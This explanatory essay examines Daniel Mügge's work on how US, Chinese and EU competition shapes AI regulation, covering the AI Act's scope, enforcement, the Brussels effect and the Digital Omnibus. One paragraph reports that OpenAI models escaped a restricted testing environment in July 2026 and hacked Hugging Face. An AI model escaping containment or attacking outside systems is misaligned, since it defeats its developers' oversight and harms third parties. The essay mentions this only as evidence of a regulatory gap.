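# Daniel Mügge on how competition between the US, China and the EU shapes AI rules

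## What does Mügge mean by regulatory interdependence in AI?

Daniel Mügge is a political economist and Professor of Political Arithmetic at the University of Amsterdam. When he took up the chair in 2016, he studied economic indicators such as GDP and how governments use them to guide policy, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Daniel Mügge, Professor of Political Arithmetic* (2016). He now leads RegulAite, a Dutch research-council project on EU AI governance and how geopolitical and economic competition shapes it, according to his Tech Policy Press profile, *Daniel Mügge*.

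Mügge's work on AI starts from the problem that even a well-drafted European rule achieves less than it would if other countries had a similar one. In *Cooperation á la carte is the way forward for EU AI regulation* (November 2021), he asked what good EU rules against hidden discrimination in software that sorts job applications would do if clients could simply turn to a service based in the US. He asked the same about strict privacy law in a Europe that imports AI systems trained on data that developers harvested unethically from people elsewhere.

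Political scientists use the term "regulatory interdependence" when the rules of one jurisdiction (a political unit that makes its own law, such as the EU, the US or China) change what another's rules can achieve or cost. In *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, Mügge (2023) takes the term from a 2001 article by David Lazer and explains it as "the domestic effects of other jurisdictions' rules".

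Mügge set out his framework for AI in *Regulatory Interdependence in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation. He argues that three things determine how far interdependence limits a jurisdiction: how strict it wants its rules to be, how large its internal market is, and how its technology compares with that of others. The EU wants strict rules and has a big market to back them, but Mügge wrote in 2021 that, by most measures, its technology sector already lagged those of the US and China.

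### Three regulatory models and the AI Act

Mügge's essay describes a world with three centres of AI regulation. China seems the most comfortable with using AI to monitor and control its population. In the US, companies have the most freedom to use AI. The EU has the highest regulatory ambitions and calls its approach "human-centered AI". The European Commission, the EU's executive, likes to present this as a third way, in which algorithms serve people instead of the state or large corporations. Mügge keeps some distance from that description, writing in 2021 that the Commission "proudly" touted it.

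In *Europe's digital dilemma*, a March 2025 interview with the University of Amsterdam, Mügge gave a less flattering reason for European strictness. Governments find it easier to be tough on foreign companies, and American or Chinese firms control most of the operating systems, cloud services and AI platforms that Europeans use. He also mentioned a European wariness of rapid change driven by very rich people, and different ideas about free speech online. The first reason complicates the framework a little, because the 2022 essay treats a jurisdiction's preferences and its technological position as separate factors. If Europe wants strict rules partly because the firms are foreign, its preferences depend partly on its technological position, and a stronger European AI industry might make it less willing to regulate AI.

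The EU put its ambitions into law with the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU published in July 2024. Most of the Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The next class, high-risk systems, includes credit scoring and software for sorting CVs, and carries the heaviest duties. Some less risky systems face only transparency rules, and the Act sets no rules for the rest. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini, according to their capabilities. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added this chapter to the Commission's draft during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

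The law applies in stages. The first bans took effect in February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models in August 2025 and most of the remaining provisions on 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems come last, in December 2027 and August 2028. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, partly because the technical standards firms would need were not ready. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Mügge wrote his 2021 article and his 2022 essay about the original draft, which had no chapter on general-purpose models, and that omission matters for how well his framework has aged.

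### Coordination, competition and spillovers

In the Heinrich Böll Foundation essay, Mügge distinguishes three forms of interdependence. One is coordination problems, which arise when governments' rules are incompatible, even if the governments want the same thing. To take an invented example, two countries might both require software for reading X-rays to be accurate but prescribe different tests and file formats. Neither country is laxer, but a manufacturer has to satisfy both, and a system built for one may not work with equipment in the other.

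Competitive dynamics begin when one jurisdiction wants stricter standards than others. Its firms then face compliance costs that their rivals abroad do not. Foreign firms must make a separate version for the strict market, make all their products to its standard, or stay out. One of Mügge's examples is a ban on banks using AI to trade stocks, which would put those banks at a disadvantage to competitors in countries without the ban. The motives behind a strict rule are hard to judge because it can reflect a real concern and also protect local producers from competition.

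This kind of competition can loosen or tighten rules. In a race to the bottom, governments loosen their rules so that their firms are not at a disadvantage. In a race to the top, strict rules in a large market lead firms and governments elsewhere to tighten theirs. Which one happens depends largely on market size. Foreign firms can ignore a small country with demanding rules, but a large jurisdiction can make compliance a condition of entering its market. The spread of EU rules in this way is usually called the Brussels effect, and Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, notes that supporters of the AI Act promised another instance of it.

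Through indirect spillovers, one country's rules can affect another even if the two don't trade. Mügge gives the example of lax logging rules in one country, which hasten the destruction of rainforest and give people everywhere reason to care. The AI equivalent is the fear that tools of oppression developed under authoritarian regimes will spread, entrench autocrats and reach terrorists. Mügge observes that economists who write about regulatory interdependence rarely include this form. He includes it because so much of the worry about AI is moral, and a government can object morally to something that never affects its own market.

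### Eight ways to respond

Mügge lists eight responses open to a government in this position. The least demanding is benign neglect, which means leaving the difference between rules as it is. It suits cases where the economic costs are low and the domestic rule works despite the difference. The government gives up little except influence over what others do.

When strict rules hurt local firms, a government may turn to regulatory competition and weaken the rules. This keeps its firms competitive but leaves its citizens less protected. The temptation is strong for anyone who sees AI as a race, and in *What is the point of “AI made in Europe”?*, Mügge (2024) found that the European Commission's strategy papers present it as one. Regulatory concessions also lower standards, but they happen because the products come from abroad, nobody offers an alternative, and the government lacks the leverage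 to insist on stricter standards. Since a government may make concessions even when it has no industry to protect, they are the more relevant danger for a jurisdiction that imports most of its AI.

Regulatory protectionism keeps domestic rules in place but sacrifices trade. Barriers shut out products that don't meet the rules, so consumers have less choice, and domestic firms can suffer too, for instance if they lose access to better foreign tools. A large jurisdiction may avoid this by externalizing its rules, that is, by getting foreign firms to follow them as a condition of market access. According to Mügge, foreign firms must find the market attractive and regulators must be able to check compliance easily. He mentions no drawback to externalizing rules, but the second condition is hard to meet in AI. An inspector can watch how a car brakes but may learn very little from a finished AI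 product about how its developer obtained the training data.

The remaining responses all involve accepting someone else's judgement to some degree. A government can push for international standards, but this typically requires consensus within an alliance strong enough to set the rules of the market, and a government that joins one gives up some freedom to choose how strict its rules are. If such standards fail, it can adopt standards written by private bodies. A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission has worked on AI since 2017. Mügge calls private standards a second-best option, useful where like-minded firms dominate a sector worldwide and know more about it than officials do. But enforcement may be weak, and industry may bend the rules to its own interest, a problem known as regulatory capture.

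Finally, under mutual recognition, each side accepts products that meet the other's rules. The EU built its single market on this principle and has used it with the US in finance. It works between jurisdictions whose rules are about equally strict but differ in the details. Each jurisdiction gives up direct control because it relies on the other's supervisors, and only a capable regulator can judge whether foreign supervision is equivalent.

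All eight moves in Mügge's list are made by governments. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold study the same contest but also treat companies as strategic players that use regulation to protect their own interests. In Mügge's list, governments mostly shield companies, consult them or keep them out, although his warning about capture shows that he recognizes companies can also use regulation for their own ends.

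### The two axes

Which response makes sense depends on the particular rule, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation essay offers a diagram to help decide. The horizontal axis shows how much cooperation a government needs from others to achieve its goal. The vertical axis shows the economic opportunity cost, meaning the gains a government forgoes by setting stricter standards than other jurisdictions. Mügge lists five areas where this cost can arise: domestic technology firms, domestic firms in other sectors, economic growth, inequality, and job losses from automation.

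Mügge gives a position on both axes only for self-driving cars. For the three other cases below, he gives a position on only one, and the other is inferred from his general criteria.

| Subject of the rule | Cooperation needed | Cost of exceeding others' standards |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Low (Mügge) | Low (Mügge) |
| Loan scoring by domestic banks | Low (Mügge) | Probably low (inferred) |
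| Consent for medical training data | Probably high (inferred) | High (Mügge) |
| Autonomous weapons | High (Mügge) | Unclear (inferred) |

Because a self-driving car is a physical object on domestic roads, the authorities there can test and ban it whatever other countries do, so they need little cooperation. Setting their own rules also has few drawbacks, because manufacturers can easily adapt cars to local requirements.

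Regulating loan scoring by domestic banks requires little international cooperation because the bank that uses the algorithm answers to domestic law. Mügge's closest example is a duty to explain AI-driven decisions to customers, which he rates as low-cost because it burdens domestic and foreign producers equally. Safeguards against discrimination in lending would probably work the same way if they bound every lender in the market. An outright ban would be more like his stock-trading example and cost more. If the bank bought its scores from a service abroad, regulation would require more cooperation, since Mügge counts the use of AI in services from abroad among the things that are hard to verify.

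Consent rules for medical data create a problem at the development stage. A developer who must get each patient's consent to share their records faces high costs, then has to sell a freely tradable product against rivals who had no such duty. Mügge therefore puts these rules high on the vertical axis. He does not say how much cooperation they need, but he lists the use of illegitimate training data among the matters that one government will struggle to check alone, and data used without consent is an obvious example.

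Autonomous weapons sit at the far end of the horizontal axis, because the harm comes from what other states build and deploy. Mügge wrote in 2021 that on the global spread of these weapons, the EU is "entirely dependent on cooperation with other major powers". Their vertical position is harder to infer. European arms makers would lose some sales under a unilateral ban, but most of the disadvantage would be military. None of his five headings covers that, so a low score on the vertical axis would be misleading.

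Mügge bases these placements on reasoning about the features of each technology. He puts no numbers on either axis and introduces his lists with the words "in principle", so the diagram is best read as a way of sorting problems.

### Cooperation "à la carte"

If a rule scores high on either axis, a government that wants stricter rules than its main competitors has a reason to seek shared standards. It can legislate alone if the rule scores low on both. Because scores vary so much from one rule to the next, no single foreign partner or forum can be right for all of AI. This reasoning underlies Mügge's earlier advice, from 2021, that the EU should cooperate "à la carte". He was arguing against a debate that treated AI regulation as one block, which the EU had to handle either alone or with a chosen partner. He was also resisting an American view of AI as a security contest in which Europe was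 naturally the junior ally.

Mügge's first choice is global standards, wherever these would match European goals. If global agreement is out of reach, the EU can settle for standards shared with a smaller group, for instance through the Trade and Technology Council it had just set up with the US, or for mutual recognition or private industry standards. Where acting alone serves its goals best, as with its data protection law, he thinks the EU should do so. In the four cases above, this means writing its own rules for cars and bank loans, looking for partners on training data, and pressing for agreement with the other major powers on weapons.

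Two partners can also agree on rules for one use of AI while disagreeing on another. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation essay, Mügge imagines the EU and the US settling on common safeguards for algorithms that score university applications but differing over those used for loans. He sees no reason why they could not have an open transatlantic market for the university algorithms and barriers for the loan algorithms.

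To support the advice, Mügge says selective cooperation has served the EU well in finance, food safety and pharmaceuticals, but the article is short and he does not go into those cases. A more serious gap is that the framework identifies where a government needs partners without showing that any are willing. The clearest example is weapons, where the EU needs cooperation most and so has no good alternative if the major powers refuse.

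Smaller jurisdictions also have fewer options. A small country that prefers strict rules may have too little demand to sustain its own AI industry or to persuade global firms to adapt their products. Mügge expects such countries to join a coalition or follow a larger power with similar views, perhaps the EU. Mügge (2024) concludes in *Regulatory interdependence in AI* that most jurisdictions end up as rule-takers, living in practice with rules made elsewhere. Interdependence also affects large jurisdictions with few regulatory worries. American and Chinese firms would benefit from global standards that open foreign markets to them, and because both governments want other countries to align with them, second-tier AI powers gain a little leverage.

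### When one model has many uses

Cooperation à la carte assumes that governments can separate the uses of AI from one another. That was reasonable in 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The general-purpose models behind ChatGPT and its successors can each draft a letter, rank job applicants or assess a borrower. The problem first showed up in the AI Act. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel while the law was still under negotiation, pointed out that the Commission's draft had not anticipated ChatGPT. The draft assigned each application a risk category based on its intended use, which Bruegel considered a poor fit for models that customers can adapt to many uses, each with its own risks. EU legislators responded by also placing duties on the providers of the models, which Tech Policy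 Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* describes as a significant shift from the original proposal.

The same objection applies to Mügge's example of university applications and loans. The EU and the US can share a standard for one and keep their own for the other if separate products do the scoring. But if both uses run on the same general-purpose model, any rule about how the developer trains or tests that model covers both, so the EU and the US can't split those rules by use.

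Mügge comes close to this problem in three texts but does not address it. In *The securitization of the EU’s digital tech regulation* he calls AI a general-purpose technology and notes that abilities such as navigation and object identification have both civilian and military uses, which makes it hard to say which applications are relevant to security. But he is writing about AI as a whole, and does not ask how a single model with many uses affects a policy of splitting rules by use. In the 2025 interview he mentions the AI Act's attempt to hold models like ChatGPT accountable, but does not return to the framework. The University of Amsterdam interviewed him in February 2026 to mark the launch of *The AI Matrix* (2026), his book with Regine Paul and Vali Stan. In that interview, *AI is about politics* (2026), he still insists that AI is "not one thing", and that ChatGPT has a very different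 impact from computer vision or smart robotics. Distinguishing between technologies in this way does not help a regulator faced with one technology that does many jobs.

It is only partly damaging, however. Rules on use still apply, because a bank that scores loans with a general-purpose model is still a domestic bank and the AI Act still classes credit scoring as high-risk. Mügge's diagram can also include duties on model providers as a separate regulatory concern. By his criteria they would probably rank high on both axes, close to consent for medical data, because a regulator has to verify how a developer built the model, often in another country, and the duties add to the cost of a product that trades freely across borders. The more AI applications rely on a few general-purpose models, the more of the EU's aims will depend on rules of this kind, where it most needs partners and loses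 most by acting alone.

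## How far can the EU make its AI rules global?

The EU would need fewer partners if foreign companies followed its rules anyway. This has happened in fields such as environmental standards and data protection, and Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, coined the phrase "Brussels effect" to describe it.

Bradford's theory of the "Brussels effect" starts with a market so large that foreign firms don't want to lose it. Its regulators adopt stricter rules than others and have the expertise to enforce them. To stay, a foreign firm must either make a separate version for that market or sell the strict version everywhere. If a single version is cheaper, the firm's products change even in countries that never passed such a law. Crum explains that the theory therefore applies only when firms can't easily take their business elsewhere ("inelasticity") and can't cheaply split their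 supply between markets ("non-divisibility").

Scholars call this change in products the de facto Brussels effect. They call it a de jure effect when foreign governments copy the law. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, show how the de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because a country's companies face little extra burden from a domestic rule if they already comply with the same EU rule. Governments may also copy a law because they think it is good, because the EU promotes it in international negotiations, or because the EU rewards them through trade rules. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had both effects. Apple and Google applied its standards worldwide, and it inspired laws in California and Brazil.

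### Market power in Mügge's framework

Mügge describes much the same process in his essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation but calls it market power and externalization. Neither the essay nor his 2021 article uses the phrase "Brussels effect". He writes that a large jurisdiction uses access to its market to make others tighten their rules, and that the EU has done this "both consciously and unintentionally". His term is a little broader than Bradford's. Alex Engler's 2022 Brookings analysis, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, says the Brussels effect works through the appeal of a market of 450 million consumers, not through coercion.

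Mügge's two conditions for externalization are an attractive market and compliance that is easy to monitor. He doesn't explain how a jurisdiction's technological standing affects externalization, but his account of regulatory concessions suggests that a threat to shut out a foreign product is more credible if customers can buy a good domestic one instead.

His list leaves out Bradford's condition of non-divisibility, which fits awkwardly with Mügge's diagram of when to seek shared standards. In the diagram, easy customization is a reason for a government to act alone, as with self-driving cars. But a manufacturer that can easily build a stricter car for Europe can still sell a laxer one elsewhere. The EU's rules on cars could therefore work well at home and change nothing abroad. That is a failure only if the aim was to set a world standard, as some European leaders wanted. When the Council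 adopted the AI Act in 2024, it announced that the law "can set a global standard".

### Why AI often fails the conditions

Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform argues in Competition Policy International's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) that Europe still meets the condition of being an attractive market. In his view, how much an economy imports matters more than its size or growth, and the EU takes about 30 per cent of the world's services imports. Meta earned 22 per cent of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24 per cent. A manufacturer that leaves Europe can send its unsold goods to another country, but a digital service can't make up the loss this way, because it can usually take on customers elsewhere without leaving.

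Monitoring is harder when training data and services come from abroad, as Mügge's examples show. If a model runs on foreign servers, the supplier controls the evidence about how the model works and can change it between tests.

Developers can also often tailor AI products to each market, especially when they build them into cars or medical devices. Crum argues that AI applications work like plug-ins, which customers can easily swap, and lack the network effects that tie people to a social media platform. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) likewise finds the EU's influence less apparent in AI than it was in e-commerce and social media.

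Siegmann and Anderljung's partial answer was that some rules affect choices developers make early on, so a company that wanted two versions would have to split the product near the start and maintain two sets of technology. This probably applies best to general-purpose models, which are expensive to train. A developer is unlikely to train a second model just for Europe if the rule is about training itself. But it can still add a filter for European users, delay a release or withhold a feature, so rules about what customers see are much less likely to spread than rules about how the model is made, which are also the hardest for regulators to monitor.

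### The CV-sorting example

In 2021, Mügge asked about hidden discrimination by US-based CV-sorting services, and the AI Act has since closed most of that loophole on paper. *Article 2*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the Act to providers that place a system on the EU market, wherever they are established, to organizations located in the EU that use a system ("deployers"), and to foreign providers and deployers if the system's output "is used in the Union".

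Suppose a Dutch employer rents CV-sorting software from a company in Texas. The Act covers both, because the Texan company is a provider on the EU market and the employer is a deployer in the EU. If the Texan company instead runs the software itself and emails back a ranked list of applicants, the Act still covers it because the Dutch employer uses the output. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Act may also cover an American company that screens candidates in Europe for its own vacancies.

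The Act classes CV-sorting as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) specify that this covers tools that score, rank or shortlist applicants. A supplier can't avoid the high-risk classification by leaving the final choice to a human recruiter, or by splitting the work across several modules that together influence the decision.

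It is not entirely clear whether the Act covers a supplier that never intended its system's output to be used in the EU. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that the article covers output "used" in the EU, while a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, refers to output "intended to be used" there. An American firm might buy the Texan software for its office in Ohio and then, without telling the supplier, use it to rank applicants for a job in Dublin. The Act covers the supplier under the article's wording but might not under the recital's.

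Mügge also asked in 2021 about AI systems trained on data that developers harvested unethically from people abroad, a problem the Act addresses less well. Article 2 covers affected persons only if they are located in the Union. A European customer may benefit from duties on the quality of training data, but someone in Kenya whose photographs were used to train the system is not an affected person under the Act.

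### From legal reach to enforcement

A company can be covered by the Act without obeying it. For now the Texan company has no high-risk duties, because those for recruitment software start only on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then generally stay outside the Act until their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Once the duties apply, the company will mostly certify itself. Crum describes a procedure in which the provider assesses whether its own risk management meets the requirements, and national authorities can investigate once the product is on the market. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of annual turnover, but only after a long process in which the company can respond and fix the problem.

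Regulators have some leverage through the Dutch employer, which Mügge's question does not take into account. An authority in the Netherlands can demand records from a Dutch company much more easily than from one in Texas, and a client that risks a penalty has reason to choose a supplier with the required documentation. However, the discrimination may stay hidden, because a rejected applicant sees only the rejection and finding a pattern requires testing the ranking on many similar CVs. Mügge's worry therefore still applies in a narrower form, since the law covers the foreign service but violations may go undetected.

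The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and has had enforcement powers since August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* that on 1 September the Commission sent questions, mostly about safety and copyright, to more than 30 AI providers. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders which complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to independently check claims about computing power and test results.

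In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident exposed a gap in the AI Act as well as in its enforcement. Article 2 generally excludes testing before a model's release, so it is unclear what the AI Office can do about the breach. The Commission has nevertheless asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how they affected the EU.

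### Is it easier to regulate foreign companies?

Mügge told the University of Amsterdam in 2025 that it is easier to be tough on foreign companies. But in his account of regulatory concessions, governments make them because they depend on foreign products. Europe's dependence on American AI therefore seems to make strict rules both easier and harder.

The two claims are compatible if they apply at different stages. Dependence on foreign AI makes strict laws easier to pass, because there are few domestic AI firms to lobby against them and few local jobs at stake. But it also makes those laws harder to enforce, because regulators' ultimate sanction is to take a product off the market, which would also punish the European hospitals and banks that rely on it. Mügge doesn't offer this reading himself, but if it is right, one would expect strict laws and cautious enforcement. The slow start of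 the AI Act fits this pattern but doesn't prove it, since a lack of staff and unfinished technical standards would also slow enforcement.

The risk of depending on AI providers also depends on whether they would give up the EU market and whether the EU could do without them. Meyers notes that tech firms have often threatened to leave Europe and then backed down. But Apple initially withheld its AI features from EU consumers, and Meta delayed its social network Threads, apparently without upsetting Europeans much. If customers can replace one AI model with another, as Crum believes, the EU can do without any single provider. Its position is weaker if all the leading providers object to the same duty, because most of them are American. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, calls US firms the leading suppliers of both models and systems to the EU. Models have also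 become much more capable since Meyers wrote in January 2025, so Europe would now lose more by going without the best ones.

Dependence on Big Tech can weaken a rule even if the EU never formally concedes anything. CircleID's *Researchers warn EU AI rules are deepening reliance on Big Tech* reports that the researchers Oleart and Flores Moleón argue large providers are becoming "co-stewards" of AI governance. These companies help turn the law into working methods for assessing risk, while public authorities rely on their infrastructure and expertise. Meyers sees industry's part in writing technical standards as a strength, because the results reflect how markets really work. Both views can be true of the same committee, and much depends on whether regulators have enough expertise of their own to notice when a company's practical objection also serves its interests.

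Mügge proposes that Europe invest in its technology industry so that it no longer has to import critical technologies. In his framework, this would reduce the pressure on Europe to make concessions, though it could also make Europe less willing to regulate.

### Rule-takers and small markets

Few other jurisdictions have even as much leverage as the EU. In his 2024 handbook chapter, Mügge concludes that most end up as rule-takers, "never mind their formal legal authority within their own borders". A small country can pass a strict AI law, but if foreign developers won't adapt their products to it, the government must accept the products as they are or do without them. In the 2022 essay, Mügge adds that strict rules do more economic harm to such countries.

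Mügge's advice to join a coalition or follow a larger power applies issue by issue. A country might follow the EU on medical AI, for example, and another power on self-driving cars.

Following the EU also has drawbacks, which Mügge says little about. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls the mandatory adoption of EU-style digital rules "regulatory imperialism" and argues that it raises compliance costs and makes it harder for local firms to compete with Western ones. ITIF is a Washington think tank that persistently criticises EU tech regulation, but the point about compliance costs doesn't depend on its politics. A law designed for a market of 450 million people may need more inspectors and auditors than a small country has. Almada's *The EU AI Act in a global perspective* (2026) argues more mildly that, for most countries, copying the AI Act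 might be neither necessary nor sufficient to deal with local concerns.

### Forecasts and evidence

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both kinds of Brussels effect were likely for parts of the law. They expected companies to sell EU-compliant medical devices and some worker-management systems abroad, but thought this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They also thought China more likely than the US to copy the law, and significant European influence more likely than a significant "Washington effect" or "Beijing effect". Engler, writing the same year, expected the law to have global impact but only a limited Brussels effect.

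Later authors have mostly moved towards Engler's view. Crum's objection concerns the text of the Act as much as the technology. Apart from its bans and some transparency duties, the Act mainly prescribes procedures. It also combines two systems, with national authorities supervising high-risk uses and the Commission supervising general-purpose models. Other countries might copy the bans but would struggle to copy the whole Act. Crum expects "experimentalist governance" instead, in which governments try different approaches, watch the results and borrow what works. Almada also thinks the Act is unlikely to become a "gold standard", because of its peculiar design and the geopolitics of AI.

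Meyers is more optimistic. He believes the EU can still set global standards if its laws are good and benefit consumers. When laws annoy consumers, firms confine the changes to Europe, as Meta did with paid, ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram. As evidence of how far European standards reach, he notes that 81 per cent of those set by CENELEC, one of the EU's standards bodies, are identical to global ones. But that figure doesn't show whether Europe led or followed, and Crum takes the same bodies' international ties as a sign that influence runs both ways. Meyers's trade figures also do more to explain why firms comply in Europe than why they would comply elsewhere.

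Crum and Meyers expose a weakness in Mügge's diagram, which treats stricter standards only as an economic cost. If customers trust compliant products more, a strict rule can help firms sell them, and firms may apply it voluntarily. There is some evidence of this. Nearly half of the companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures have no legal duty to follow it, according to research reported in Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026). However, a company can easily cite a law without changing its products. The statistic also excludes companies that don't mention the Act.

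There is little evidence that other governments are copying the EU's AI Act. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* gives Chile as an example of legislators emulating it to a significant extent. The US government is instead urging countries not to create new AI rules or regulators, through the Carolina Principles, which the White House official Michael Kratsios launched at a G20 meeting in September 2026. The same month, the New York Times wrote that the AI Act, once a blueprint, had become a cautionary tale.

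Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the news site Axios at that G20 meeting that American safeguards were coming anyway. In her view, Europe regulates in advance, while the US gets similar results through court cases and hundreds of state laws. Stan tests this against an August 2026 settlement in which Meta agreed with 51 attorneys general to limit teenagers to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook. The settlement supports her claim about similar results, but it concerns social media and binds only Meta. Even if American AI law does converge with Europe's, that would be a Brussels effect only if American courts and states were following the EU. Convergence would still help the EU in Mügge's terms, because strict rules cost less when competitors face similar ones.

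After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by Uuk, and Virkkunen is pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Mügge had recommended shared standards of this kind in 2021, where they match European goals. The Commission would need them less if the AI Act were spreading through the market alone.

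## Does competition with the US and China weaken EU AI rules?

When a European AI company grows more slowly than an American or Chinese rival, its managers and government ministers may blame the cost of the testing and documentation that strict EU rules require, and legislators may then weaken the rules. Mügge includes this regulatory competition in his list of responses, and it can start a race to the bottom.

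The AI Act also binds foreign companies that sell in Europe, so it puts European firms at a disadvantage mainly in markets abroad, or when compliance takes a larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. But governments may loosen rules simply because they believe the rules are holding firms back. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties before they took effect, so those duties can explain little of Europe's lag, except where companies invested less because they expected them.

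### The race in the Commission's documents

In *EU AI sovereignty for whom, to what end, and to whose benefit?* (*Journal of European Public Policy*, 2024), Mügge examined the Commission's AI strategy since 2018 and the negotiations over the AI Act. The strategy documents include the 2018 Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, its 2021 update and the 2020 White Paper on AI. He asked what the EU meant by "AI sovereignty", roughly a political community's ability to decide for itself how to build and use AI. He argued that the phrase is popular because it is vague, and that it hides three trade-offs.

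Mügge distinguishes two kinds of sovereignty the EU could defend. Under jurisdictional sovereignty, European authorities and companies join forces against the US and China. Citizen sovereignty would instead protect people from large tech companies, presumably including European ones. He found that the Commission favoured the jurisdictional version and rarely criticised the commercial motives behind AI.

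The EU also has to decide whether to use its independence to win the AI race or to leave it. People who believe that prosperity depends on AI, and that the winner takes most of the gains, will want Europe to speed up. Those more worried about inequality, worse jobs or environmental damage may want the EU to use that independence to put those problems first. The Commission chose to race, writing in its White Paper that the race for global leadership was under way. Its strategy called for a faster rollout of AI throughout society to catch up with the US and China.

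The remaining trade-off is between benefits for Europeans and responsibility towards everyone else. A policy with global aims might avoid draining poorer countries of AI specialists, or restrict the outsourcing of the most degrading jobs in the AI supply chain. Mügge found little concern for people outside the EU. The Commission recognised the environmental cost of mining and electricity use, but showed little willingness to slow down because of it.

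These priorities carried over into the AI Act. The European Parliament had proposed amendments that at least mentioned environmental damage and help for people who lose out from digitalisation. According to Mügge, little of this reached the final text, and what was kept "lacks concreteness and teeth".

Strategy papers are good evidence of how the Commission justifies its policy but weaker evidence of what officials privately want, because officials write them to persuade national governments and companies, and talk of a race may help raise money. The papers also can't show what effect that talk had. The Commission described a race in 2020 and still proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the idea is clearly compatible with ambitious regulation. Parliament's amendments might have failed even without foreign competition, for instance if national governments thought an AI law was the wrong place for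 social policy. Comparing drafts shows which amendments disappeared, but blaming competition would require knowing who objected to them and why.

### Is the race a political choice?

Mügge concludes that the EU's strategy came from political choices and did not follow naturally from the technology. His co-written book *The AI Matrix* makes a similar argument about AI in general, treating grand stories about AI as "rhetorical ammunition" in fights over who controls the technology and who gains from it. The race with China is one such story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind the Chinese.

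The book also argues that competition between the US and China increasingly dominates the AI economy and entrenches dependencies around the world. This makes it harder to call the race a choice, at least for Europe. The EU can stop describing its own policy as a race, but it can't stop the US and China from competing or easily avoid the products that result. When the book came out, Mügge told the University of Amsterdam that people should not think of AI as a "technological meteor" and can simply say no to it where appropriate. Saying no is easiest with a particular use, such as emotion recognition at work, but if Europe wants a different kind of AI, someone also has to build it.

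In his 2025 interview with the University of Amsterdam, Mügge also replied to policymakers who wanted looser rules to make European tech more competitive. He pointed out that the US combines rapid growth with extreme income inequality, high stress and shorter lives, and said Europe should put well-being above uncontrolled technological development. This argument about Europe's priorities doesn't settle whether looser rules would help European firms, and America's shorter life expectancy has many causes unrelated to how it regulates technology.

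### What the Digital Omnibus changed

A few months after that interview, the policymakers he disagreed with got much of what they wanted. Their case drew on a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. According to Countercurrents' *Europe’s Tech Sovereignty Demands More Than Competitiveness* (2025), Draghi attributed the productivity gap between the US and the EU largely to Europe's weaker tech sector.

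EU leaders responded in November 2024 by calling for a "simplification revolution". By the time the AI law passed, the Commission had proposed ten packages to simplify EU law on subjects from farming to chemicals, according to the Council announcement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The revision of the AI Act was therefore part of a much wider effort to reduce burdens on business, and some of it might have happened without an AI race.

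The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, was meant to strengthen competitiveness and lighten the burden on businesses. The Commission also said that the Act was not ready to apply, because technical standards were missing and member states were late in appointing authorities. It did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical. It estimated savings of about 297 to 433 million euros.

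Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), differs considerably from the proposal.

| Subject | Original AI Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Rules apply from August 2026 | Date depends on standards or other support tools | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products | Rules apply from August 2027 | Date depends on standards or other support tools | August 2028 |
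| Staff knowledge of AI | Firms must ensure it | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Firms must take measures to support it |
| Systems in high-risk areas that providers judge not to be high-risk | Providers must register them | No registration | Registration with less information |
| AI-generated sexual images of real people without consent | No explicit ban | No explicit ban | Ban from December 2026 |

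The legislators kept some duties that the Commission had wanted to drop. They also preferred fixed dates to letting the Commission largely decide the timing, as Fudan University observed during the negotiations.

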